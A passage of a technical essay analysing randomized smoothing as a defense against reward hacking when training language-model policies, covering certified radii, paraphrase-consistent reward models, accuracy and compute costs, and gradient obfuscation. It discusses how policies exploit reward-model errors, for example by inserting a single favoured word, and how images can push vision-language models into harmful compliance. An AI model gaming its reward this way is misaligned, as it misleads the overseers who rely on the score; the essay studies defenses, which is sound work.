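| Spam in SpamAssassin emails, 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news in LUN, 270 words | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

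Predicting a review's star rating is arguably the closest of these tasks to scoring an answer, since both call for a graded judgment. It also has the smallest certified radii, with at least half of the Yelp reviews at zero. Spam and unreliable news are easier to recognize from scattered words.

The main result in *AdaptDel* is an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts within the certified radius. With a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, replacing one word of a 228-word email can produce about 11 million different texts, and inserting one word about as many again. Each further edit multiplies the total by several million, or nearly seven orders of magnitude, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to roughly five more edits. On the spam and news tasks, where the gains were this large, AdaptDel+ raised the average radius from about 5 edits to between 11 and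 12.

Almost all of these texts are ordinary prose with random words mixed in. A language model trained to write fluently would rarely produce them, so counting them is a poor way to estimate how many of a policy's possible answers the certificate covers.

### How many edits separate two answers

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both compare different answers to the same prompt, so the certified radius matters most relative to the distance between those answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, includes a short example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

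The short answer has three words and the long one has eight. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, they share only the word "and". The way to turn the short answer into the long one with the fewest edits is to keep "and", replace "dolphin" with one of the six words before "and" in the long answer, insert the other five, and replace "shark" with "dolphins". That makes seven edits, one more than the largest radius possible at 90 percent deletion.

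Most chatbot answers are much longer. The number of edits between two answers is at least the length of the longer one minus the length of their longest common subsequence. If two 200-word answers have a longest common subsequence of 60 words, they are at least 140 edits apart, but a certificate at 95 percent deletion covers at most 13.

Deleting more words extends the radius but leaves the reward model very little text to score. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying k edits means keeping no more than about 0.69/k of the words. To certify changes to a tenth of an answer's words, the reward model would have to score fragments of about seven words, however long the answer was. For changes to half of the words, the fragments would be only one or two words long. The same limit appears in the *RS-Del* results on malicious software, where deleting 99.5 percent of each file gave a median radius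 of 137 bytes, only about 0.06 percent of the file.

The certificate protects against one kind of reward hacking, in which a policy adds a short phrase to an otherwise unchanged answer. If a reward model overrated any answer that mentioned goblins, inserting a single "goblin" could raise the smoothed reward by at most 0.1 at 90 percent deletion. If the policy mentioned goblins in every sentence, the limit would soon be too loose to be useful.

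### Small edits that should change the reward

Some small edits should change the reward a lot. "The bridge is not safe to cross" is one edit away from "The bridge is safe to cross", and a dose of 500 milligrams is one edit away from a dose of 50. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", which is one edit away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat", so a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 must be wrong about at least one of the three.

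Suppose the bridge is safe and a perfect reward model gives the true sentence 1 and the false one 0. After smoothing with 90 percent deletion, the word "not" remains in a tenth of the copies, so the gap between the two rewards is at most 0.1. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the true sentence against the false one by e¹⁰ (about 22,000) under the original reward, but by at most e (about 2.7) under the smoothed reward. The developer could restore the gap by multiplying the smoothed reward by ten, but this would also increase the largest possible gain from a false one-word exploit tenfold.

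The scores can stay in the right order even though the gap between them shrinks. Best-of-n depends only on that order, so it could still pick the true sentence if the reward model scored enough noisy copies to detect the small difference.

Certifying a model against every word replacement can require it to answer some math problems incorrectly. *CluCERT* defines its certificate as covering every replacement of up to a given number of words, and its average radius on school math problems was 1.16. Changing a number in such a problem usually changes the correct answer. A model with a certified radius of 1 would have to give the same answer to both versions, so at least one of its answers would be wrong.

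Edit distance can also place two texts with the same meaning far apart. Wu and colleagues paraphrase the longer ocean answer as "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins." The paraphrase is nine edits from that answer, while the two original answers are seven edits apart. The last column of the table shows how much the smoothed reward could change at 90 percent deletion.

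| Change | Edits | Should the reward change? | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin and eagle" | 1 | Yes, an eagle does not live in the ocean | 0.10 |
| "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin" | 2 | No | 0.19 |
| "Dolphin and shark" to the longer answer | 7 | Yes, the prompt asked for two animals | 0.52 |
| The longer answer to its paraphrase | 9 | No | 0.61 |

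The limit is tightest for the factual error and loosest for the harmless paraphrase, the reverse of what a developer would want.

### Scoring paraphrases alike

Paraphrasing could serve as noise that is meant to preserve an answer's meaning. Another language model would reword the answer several times, and the smoothed reward would be the average score of the versions. Each version would be a complete, readable text, unlike the fragments that deletion leaves.

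A certificate for this method would have to cover distance in meaning, so its proof would need to show that two answers with the same meaning lead to nearly the same distribution of paraphrases. A simple formula gives the probability of each set of random deletions, but no such formula describes the output of a neural network that rewrites text. The network might also reverse the meaning of a sentence by leaving out a "not". It would probably restore missing punctuation, one of the flaws that Bukharin and colleagues exploited, but a faithful paraphrase of a long, flattering answer is likely to remain long and flattering.

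Reward models have narrow errors that paraphrasing could average out. Wu and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test, and altered them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some alterations were natural, such as paraphrases and typos, while others were more contrived, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of the text or misleading comments to code. They tested ten leading reward models, and many of the alterations reduced accuracy to below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the math problems, the correct answer always used one format for its final result and the wrong answer used another. Swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

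Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For an answer x with human rating s, the loss was

(r(x) − s)² + α · (r(x) − r(paraphrase of x))²

with α = 10. The table shows how often this model and an ordinary one ranked the better answer first, before and after the alterations.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | Consistent, original text | Consistent, altered text |
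|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Consistency training roughly halved the loss of accuracy on chat and difficult chat and reduced it by about a quarter on reasoning. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts, and on safety prompts it lowered accuracy on the altered texts too. On paraphrases alone, the ordinary model lost between 5 and 12 percentage points. Consistency training removed most of this loss on chat and safety prompts but almost none on difficult chat, and it slightly increased the loss on reasoning.

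The consistent reward model was also more useful for selecting answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, and in some tests also trained a policy on the chosen answers. Another language model rated the consistent model's results better in up to 59 percent of comparisons.

Consistency training gives no certificate, but it allows a one-word change to shift the score by any amount. A reward model can learn to give "The bridge is safe to cross" and "You can cross the bridge safely" the same score while giving "The bridge is not safe to cross" a much lower one. The added penalty only pulls scores together, so the model has to learn from the human ratings that "not" matters. If the automatic paraphraser drops the word by mistake, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore it.

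## What smoothing costs in accuracy and computation

Randomly deleting words can remove an exploit, but it can also remove the one word that makes an answer right. Gaussian noise has the same drawback. To get a larger certified radius, a developer has to accept a reward model that distinguishes less sharply between answers. Certifying a single answer can also take thousands of runs of the reward model. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy and the added computation mainly on image classifiers, and they have found partial remedies for each.

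### The same limit for exploits and improvements

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the smoothed rewards of two inputs at a distance D from each other can differ by at most

2Φ(D/(2σ)) − 1

Smoothing limits how much the scores of two answers can differ, whether or not the difference is deserved. The limit depends on the largest difference between the shares of the two answers' noise clouds that can fall in any one region. Suppose that a real improvement moves an answer by a distance of 1, and an exploit moves it by 0.25.

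| Noise level σ | Largest gain from the improvement | Largest gain from the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 roughly halves the limit for the exploit but lowers the limit for the improvement by only slightly more than a quarter. Raising σ from 1 to 2 halves both limits. Because both limits then shrink by the same factor, rescaling the rewards would restore the exploit along with the improvement, as with random deletion. Making the noise much wider than the real differences between answers therefore has almost no benefit.

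Smoothing doesn't make every reward model less accurate. Cohen and colleagues proved that it leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and averaging similarly preserves a constant slope in the reward. Smoothing reduces accuracy at thresholds and around small groups of good answers.

### Accuracy on images and on pairs of answers

Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results show the trade-off. The table gives the share of test images that each smoothed classifier labeled correctly, and the share for which the correct label was also provably stable within a given radius.

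| Noise level σ | Correct | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Certified at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

The zeros result from both the noise and the number of noisy copies. With 100,000 copies per image, smoothing could not prove any radius above about 3.8σ, even when every copy got the same label.

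Better networks have since raised these figures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) certified 71 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 by removing the noise before classification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested a similar combination of denoiser and large classifier at σ = 0.5. It was right on 59.4 percent of images and certifiably right on 51.6 percent at radius 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on the setup, even with modern networks.

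For a reward model, the corresponding measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the answer that people preferred gets the higher smoothed reward. Random guessing would score 50 percent. A developer would plot this accuracy on held-out pairs for a range of noise levels, starting at σ = 0. A second curve could count only the pairs that a certificate guarantees will stay correctly ordered within a chosen radius.

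The apparent harm from a given noise level depends on which pairs of answers are used to test it. Preference data often pair answers from different models, and these answers may be far apart. A policy late in training tends to write similar answers to the same prompt, so the distance D between them is small, which tightly limits the gap between their smoothed rewards. A noise level that looks harmless on the original data could therefore erase most of the reward differences that training still needs. Testing on pairs sampled from the current policy would reveal this.

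### An average can hide the worst losses

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) found that noise hurts some classes far more than others. The researchers trained and smoothed classifiers at several noise levels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The last two columns give the average certified radius, first counting misclassified images as zero and then excluding them.

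| Noise level σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

For correctly classified images, the radius kept growing with more noise. The average radius over all images peaked at about σ = 0.5, because beyond that the added errors outweighed the larger radii. At σ = 1 the classifier still recognized most ships but only about a fifth of the cats.

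The explanation is geometric. Suppose one class fills a ball of radius 1 and another class fills the space around it. At the center of the ball, the smoothed classifier returns the first class only if at least half of the noisy copies land inside the ball. This holds for noise levels σ up to 0.85 in two dimensions, 0.10 in 100 dimensions, and 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Above these levels, the smoothed classifier never returns the first class, even though the original classifier recognized it perfectly.

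Mohapatra and colleagues proved results of this kind for classes whose regions are enclosed or partly enclosed by others. Their theorems concern votes, so they don't apply directly to an average score, though the two-bump example showed a similar effect on scores. The theorems are relevant to comparisons, because the answers that beat a given reference answer also form a region, and smoothing can shrink it. Correct solutions to a math problem might form such a region, surrounded by wrong solutions that look much like them. Researchers should therefore report pairwise accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, since a good average on chat could hide a large drop on mathematics.

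### Training on noisy inputs

An ordinary network does badly on noisy inputs because it wasn't trained on any. In high dimensions, almost every noisy copy of an image lies far from the original, in a region that contains no natural images. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier trained only on clean images, accuracy on the median class fell from 78 percent without noise to 10 percent at σ = 0.25 and zero at σ = 0.5.

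The standard remedy is to add the same noise during training. The accuracies of 67, 57 and 44 percent above come from networks trained this way. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was lower when the training noise differed from the smoothing noise, and that too little training noise seemed worse than too much.

A developer could train a reward model with noise added to both answers in each preference pair. Suppose that the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 in one noisy version of a pair and 0.5 in another. The average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.40. The smoothed probability, which is the average of the two probabilities, is 0.7 and has a loss of 0.36. The average loss over noisy versions is never lower than the loss of the smoothed probability, so training that reduces the average loss lowers an upper bound on the smoothed model's loss. Cohen and colleagues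 used the same inequality to justify noisy training for classifiers.

Mohapatra and colleagues proved that noisy training can leave the imbalance between classes in place or cause it. A simplified version of their example puts all the data on a line. Class A makes up half of the data and sits at 0. Class B has 49 percent of the data at −1 and the remaining 1 percent at 20. At σ = 6, the noise makes the two main groups overlap almost completely, and the smoothed classifier labels the points at −1 as class A by a vote of about 51 to 49, because the group at 0 is slightly larger. It therefore gets 51 percent of the data right. If all of class B were at −1, the same procedure would classify everything correctly.

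### Removing the noise before scoring

Another remedy is to remove the noise from each copy before scoring it, as Shumitskaya and colleagues did for image quality. Placing a denoiser in front of a trained model avoids retraining, and the smoothing theorem still holds because the denoiser and the model together form one function. Carlini and colleagues did this with an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier. Their certified accuracy of 71 percent was 30 percentage points above the best earlier result with a denoiser and 14 points above that of any earlier certified method.

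According to *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), denoisers often replace the original object in an image with invented content, which lowers robustness. The paper proposes using the classifier's confidence to identify such images and fine-tuning the classifier only on the others. This improves certified accuracy but loses the convenience of using the classifier unchanged.

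For text, the denoiser could be a language model that fills in deleted words. Like a paraphraser, it could change the meaning, for example by replacing a wrong dose with the usual one. The reward model would then score a claim that was not in the policy's answer. A strong denoiser could also turn poor answers into good ones, and the smoothed reward would then partly measure the quality of the denoiser's edits.

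### What changes with the number of dimensions

With Gaussian noise, the certified radius does not depend on the number of dimensions when it is measured in Euclidean distance, but it shrinks as dimensions are added when the attacker may change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that in d dimensions the largest certifiable change per coordinate is at most a constant times σ/√d.

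The proof considers a classifier that depends only on the sum of all d coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so it typically shifts the sum by σ√d. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε shifts the sum by εd, so a change of about σ/√d per coordinate is enough to match the noise. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99 percent to 1 percent, the Gaussian certificate covers a change of only 0.003 in each pixel value, or about three quarters of one brightness level out of 255.

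The theorem covers certificates that use only the vote shares, with symmetric noise drawn independently from the same distribution in each coordinate. Changing the shape of the noise can shrink the certified radius. With uniform noise of the same standard deviation, even the Euclidean radius for such an image would be below 0.0045, compared with 1.16 for Gaussian noise.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, studied which noise works best for different limits on an attacker's changes. When the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, uniform noise in a cube raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 40 to 49 percent at a total change of 1. When the limit is on Euclidean distance, none of the alternatives they tried beat Gaussian noise.

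They also proved a more general limit, which holds even if the noise varies from input to input. It rests on two requirements:

- **Stability:** if a class wins at one input by more than a set margin, it must not lose at any input within the certified radius.
- **Usefulness:** for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some classifier must have clearly different vote shares at the two.

When the margin is small enough, no noise that meets both requirements can give a Euclidean radius that grows with the number of dimensions, and the certifiable change per coordinate again shrinks like 1/√d. The result assumes two classes and a certificate based only on the vote share.

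Both limits also apply to the average of a reward between 0 and 1, because a reward function, like a classifier, can give 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. The limits don't apply to certificates that use the variance or the full distribution of the noisy scores. Yang and colleagues suggest using this kind of extra information as one way around the barrier, though an earlier method that used it was about 100 times slower. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead applies the noise in lower-dimensional spaces.

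The per-coordinate limit matters more for policies that generate images than for those that write text. A language model changes an answer by replacing whole words, which alters many numbers at a few positions in the embeddings, so it can't slightly change every number. Both theorems also assume numerical inputs, so they don't cover edit distance.

Length still matters for text. With embeddings 1 apart, as in the earlier example, replacing a tenth of the words moves a 1,000-word answer by 10, compared with 3.2 for a 100-word answer. The certified radius can grow to match only if longer answers tolerate more noise. Larger images do tolerate more, because neighboring pixels repeat the same information. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and gives twice the radius. A long answer may repeat its tone in every sentence, but a wrong number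 may appear only once.

### How many noisy copies a certificate needs

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a large network, so a certificate relies on a sample. Suppose that all n noisy copies vote for the same answer. The true share could still be somewhat below 100 percent. With 99.9 percent confidence it is at least 0.001^(1/n), because a lower share would produce n identical votes less than once in a thousand trials. The largest certifiable radius is therefore

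σ Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

The last column of the table gives the cost of a training step with 512 answers.

| Noisy copies n | Proved vote share | Largest radius | Reward model runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.00σ | 5,120 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 51,200 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 512,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 5.12 million |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 51.2 million |

If the hardware could score 1,000 answers per second, computing the rewards for one step would take about eight and a half minutes with 1,000 copies per answer, compared with half a second without smoothing.

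These radii assume unanimous votes. If 90 percent of the copies agree, the radius is about 0.75σ with 100 copies and 1.1σ with 1,000, and more copies cannot raise it above 1.28σ. The number of copies needed does not depend on the number of dimensions. The 99.9 percent confidence applies to one answer at a time, not to a whole training run.

Certifying an average score also takes many copies. For rewards between 0 and 1, under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true average could exceed the measured one by as much as 0.19 with 100 copies and 0.06 with 1,000. If an answer has a measured smoothed reward of 0.6, its ceiling after a move of one noise level is 0.96 with 100 copies and 0.92 with 1,000. It would be 0.895 if the average were known exactly.

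Using the smoothed reward without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, the classifier got 65 percent of the pictures right and declined to answer on 12 percent. The experiments on increasing a smoothed classifier's score used 20 copies per step.

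If too few noisy copies of each answer are scored, best-of-n selection favors answers whose noise happened to raise their average. If the noisy scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 20 copies has a typical error of 0.22. Among 1,000 equally good answers, the winner's score would then be too high by about 0.7 points on average. With 1,000 copies of each answer, the excess would be 0.1. Scoring the leading candidates again with fresh noise would remove most of this error with little extra computation.

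### Fewer copies, smaller radius

One way to save computation is to accept a smaller radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for models that answer questions about images. An attacker can alter an image so that such a model complies with a harmful request. The method adds noise to copies of the image, generates an answer for each, has a second language model label each answer as harmful or harmless, and takes a vote over the labels.

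They derived an approximate formula for the share of the ideal radius that remains with n copies:

1 − 1.64 z/√n

Seferis and colleagues use a confidence level of 99.9 percent, for which z is 3.29. The formula, which assumes that the winning class has at least 70 percent of the vote for nearly all inputs, gives 46 percent for 100 copies and 83 percent for 1,000. In their tests, 100 copies gave about 60 percent of the radius obtained with 1,000, and about half of that obtained with 10,000. They describe the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples as minimal, but half of the radius is a considerable loss.

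Processing the copies together also saved time. On four graphics processors, up to about 50 copies took roughly as long as a single answer, 1.6 seconds, while 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The saving depends on spare processor capacity, which a training run that already scores hundreds of answers at once may not have.

The certificate also depends on the model that labels the answers. Seferis and colleagues proved that the radius remains valid if this model errs less than half of the time, but the proof assumes that it makes both kinds of mistakes equally often. If 60 percent of the answers are harmful, and the model labels 40 percent of those as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake, "harmless" still wins with 64 percent of the votes. A reward model with a one-sided bias could invalidate a certificate of true quality in the same way. Seferis and colleagues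 left the prompt text unchanged in their experiments, and they call the choice of noise for prompts an open problem.

### One run instead of thousands

The sensitivity-limited networks mentioned earlier need only one run because they don't use sampling. But Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, which most language models depend on, have no such limit, so developers would have to redesign those layers. These networks are also less accurate. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the best one was certifiably right on 41.2 percent of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, while smoothing reached 56.1 percent with an older network.

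*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts that sampling would produce. This made certification about 600 times faster on CIFAR-10, but creating the training data took 180 to 190 hours of sampling. The predicted counts can be too favorable, which makes the certified radius too large. With a reward model, the predictor would be another learned score that the policy could exploit.

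The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues give a weaker guarantee than the full smoothing certificate. The method runs the full certificate on a calibration set of a few hundred unlabeled inputs, then uses the results to choose a confidence threshold for a test that takes little computation. The test adds noise to a new input once, runs the classifier, and approves the input if the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold. The guarantee is that, on average over future inputs, the test will at most 5 percent of the time approve an input whose label an attacker has changed.

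To allow for the attacker, the calibration has to meet a stricter target than 5 percent. For Gaussian noise and a radius r, the target is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

At σ = 0.5, the required error rate is 2.7 percent for a radius of 0.14, 0.4 percent for 0.5 and 0.08 percent for 0.75. The method counts one extra error as a precaution, so with 500 calibration inputs the lowest rate it can establish is 1 in 501, or 0.2 percent. It therefore cannot guarantee a radius of 0.75 without more calibration data or a more computationally intensive form of calibration.

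In the main ImageNet test, full smoothing used 2,000 runs per image and certified 70 percent of images at radius 0.14. The proxy certified 56 percent with 51 runs, using 50 to determine the label and one to decide approval. At radius 0.5, full smoothing certified 55 percent and the proxy 29 percent. The proxy's losses were larger on a news classifier, where the share of certified texts fell from 89 to 71 percent with one inserted token and from 39 to 10 percent with four. Developers can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. In the main test, this recovered all of the lost approvals but took 829 runs per image.

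The guarantee suits policy training poorly for two reasons. It allows some errors on average across inputs, so up to 26 of 512 answers in a step could be false approvals, and training would reinforce any that scored highly. It also assumes that unaltered inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the calibration set, but training changes the distribution of the policy's answers. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent inputs when the distribution shifts. With 500 answers and 2,000 runs each, that would take a million runs, about as many as two training steps with 1,000 copies per answer. Recalibrating every hundred steps would be feasible, but the guarantee would weaken in between as the policy moved away from the answers used to set the threshold.

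## Whether noise stops an optimizer or only hides the gradient

A developer who gives up the certificate can score each answer on a few noisy copies instead of thousands. The evidence that smoothing works must then come from experiments in which someone optimizes hard against the noisy reward and fails to exploit it. Security researchers distrust such experiments because randomness can hide which direction raises the score without removing the errors an optimizer could exploit.

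### Random defenses that failed

Gradient obfuscation occurs when a defense looks strong only because it hides the direction an attack needs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for it in nine defenses of image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on it, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

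One of the broken defenses resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the classifier still got 32.8 percent of the images right. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the average over the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

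Averaging a randomized classifier over its random choices gives a smoothed classifier, g. An attacker who averages is therefore attacking g whether the defender computes the average or returns a single random draw. The only difference is that with single draws, the attacker has to do the averaging.

Athalye and colleagues listed several symptoms of obfuscation. Two of them are that random search finds failures a gradient-based attack misses, and that attacks that ignore the gradient do better than attacks that use it. A developer could apply similar checks to a noisy reward. If best-of-n selection finds badly overrated answers while reinforcement learning doesn't, the reward still has exploitable errors and the training run failed to find them.

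Later work called for the same kind of test. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses. Those researchers advocate designing new attacks for each new defense instead of relying on well-known ones. NIST names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defense that have held up. In *Position*, a critique of security research on language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count random preprocessing of inputs among the ad hoc defenses whose security nobody can quantify. They recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions and distinguish reducing average failures from preventing the worst ones.

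### Attacking the smoothed model itself

This criticism does not apply to a correct certificate, which covers every input within the radius however an attacker searches. Athalye and colleagues left two defenses that had proofs out of their study.

Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers using the loss of the averaged output, which is the output the smoothed classifier uses. An earlier attempt had used the average loss over noisy copies, which rewards the attacker for further increasing the loss on copies that are already misclassified. With one noisy copy per step, the new attack did worse than an ordinary attack on the unsmoothed network, but it grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128. The classifier's apparent robustness therefore depended on how much computation the attacker used, while its certified accuracy stayed the same.

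They then trained networks on the inputs that their attack found. On CIFAR-10, the share of images with provably correct classifications rose from 43 to 58 percent at radius 0.5, and from 22 to 38 percent at radius 1. Adversarial training against the unsmoothed network raised certified accuracy noticeably less. A developer who plans to smooth a reward model should therefore search for answers that the smoothed model scores too highly and retrain on them.

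An uncertified noisy reward has no proven bound. If a policy fails to exploit it, the noise may have removed the reward's errors, or training may have been too short or too noisy for the policy to find them.

### One noisy score is enough to train on

A policy does not need the gradient of the reward model. The basic policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, samples an answer x, takes its score minus a baseline b, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

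(score − b) · ∇log π(x)

where π(x) is the probability of the answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used this update for language models, with the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. The score enters only as a number that multiplies the update. As *Learning to Present* (2026), a paper on training models to make slides, puts it, the reward is "never differentiated through".

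Suppose the developer scores each answer once, with noise ε drawn afresh each time. For a baseline that does not depend on the answer, the expected update is

E[(r(x + ε) − b) ∇log π(x)]
= E[(g(x) − b) ∇log π(x)]
= ∇E[g(x)]

The first step averages over the noise, which does not depend on the policy's parameters. The second uses the identity π(x) ∇log π(x) = ∇π(x). The baseline drops out because the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

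Training on single noisy scores therefore follows the gradient of the average smoothed reward. In the long run, the noise does not hide this gradient, because ordinary training already does the averaging that Athalye and colleagues had to add to their attacks. Any protection must come from changing the objective from r to g.

Suppose a correct answer scores 0.6 on every noisy copy. A worthless answer scores 1.0 as written, but only 8 percent of its noisy copies keep that score and the rest score 0.3, so its smoothed reward is about 0.36. Training without noise would favor the worthless answer. Training with fresh noise would occasionally give it a 1.0, but would favor the correct answer on average. If every noisy copy of the worthless answer scored 1.0, the noise would make no difference.

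Part of the theory behind certificates also holds when training uses single noisy scores. If r lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian, the limit on how steep g can be holds even if no one measures g. Many noisy copies are needed to estimate g at a particular answer. Training on single scores maximizes their mean, not their median, so a developer who wants the median's resistance to rare spikes has to score several noisy copies of each answer.

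### The price is variance

Noise makes individual updates less reliable. With K answers per step, it adds roughly

(1/K) · E[s²(x) ‖∇log π(x)‖²]

to the variance of the update, where s²(x) is the variance of the score over noisy copies of x. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved a similar result for any noise in the reward that averages to zero: the update stays correct on average, and the added variance shrinks as the number of sampled attempts grows. They also proved that a systematic bias in the reward biases the update, however many attempts one averages over.

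They went on to ask whether a fixed budget is better spent on many attempts with noisy scores or fewer attempts with accurate ones. For smoothing, a rough calculation puts the best number of noisy copies per answer at

(noise in one score / spread of smoothed scores) · √(cost of writing an answer / cost of scoring a copy)

with a minimum of one. If the noise is as large as the spread and writing an answer costs nine times as much as scoring a copy, the best number is three. A step with 512 answers would then take 1,536 runs of the reward model, compared with 512,000 for a certificate based on 1,000 copies per answer.

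Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, complicates this. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division amplifies noise on prompts where the rewards vary little. Smoothing tends to make this worse because it brings the scores of similar answers closer together and adds noise to each. Suppose the smoothed rewards in a large group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the average update is about a quarter as large as it would be with exact smoothed rewards. Prompts on which the reward model is sensitive to noise therefore count for less in training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that randomly flipping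 some pass-or-fail rewards weakens the learning signal and leads to a worse final policy.

Noise can also speed up training. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) added fresh random noise directly to rule-based scores for tasks such as school mathematics, which leaves each answer's average score unchanged. On average, GRPO with this noise matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps. Wei and colleagues explain that when every answer in a group gets the same score, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the group, while noise produces an update that may encourage exploration. This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because such an update is random. But the experiment is direct evidence that a noisy score need not slow an optimizer down.

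### Fresh noise and fixed noise

The derivation requires new noise each time the policy produces an answer. A developer might instead draw a set of perturbations once and reuse it, which makes scores reproducible. The average over m fixed perturbations,

(1/m) · (r(x + ε₁) + … + r(x + ε_m))

is a new deterministic reward with its own false peaks.

In the earlier example, the reward is 10 points too high on an interval of width 0.02. With σ = 0.1, exact smoothing reduces the largest error to 0.8 points. With ten fixed perturbations, the error is 1 point wherever one of them lands in the interval and 2 points wherever two do, which will almost certainly happen somewhere if the ten are drawn at random. The difference is greater in a space with many dimensions, where exact smoothing nearly eliminates such a narrow error, but ten fixed perturbations leave ten separate places where the reward is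 1 point too high. Using more perturbations lowers these peaks but requires more runs per answer.

An attack on the random-resizing defense is an example of an optimizer adapting to fixed noise. The defense's designers optimized the attack against a fixed set of patterns, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to them, so it often failed on new ones. Overfitting weakened the attack, but in policy training it would be harmful because the policy would learn answers that score well under the stored perturbations and worse under new ones.

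Fixed noise also invalidates the sampling part of a certificate. The 99.9 percent confidence holds only if the noise is independent of the answer being certified. A policy trained against the same perturbations may have found answers that get an unusually high average reward under them. The developer therefore has to certify the final answers with noise that the policy has never encountered.

Storing scores can turn fresh noise into fixed noise. *Learning to Present* uses a language model as a judge and saves its scores, so an identical input always gets the same score. If a developer saved a single noisy score for each answer, an answer that scored too high by chance would keep that score, and training would over-reward it each time the policy repeated it. Long answers rarely recur word for word, so this matters mostly for short answers and late in training.

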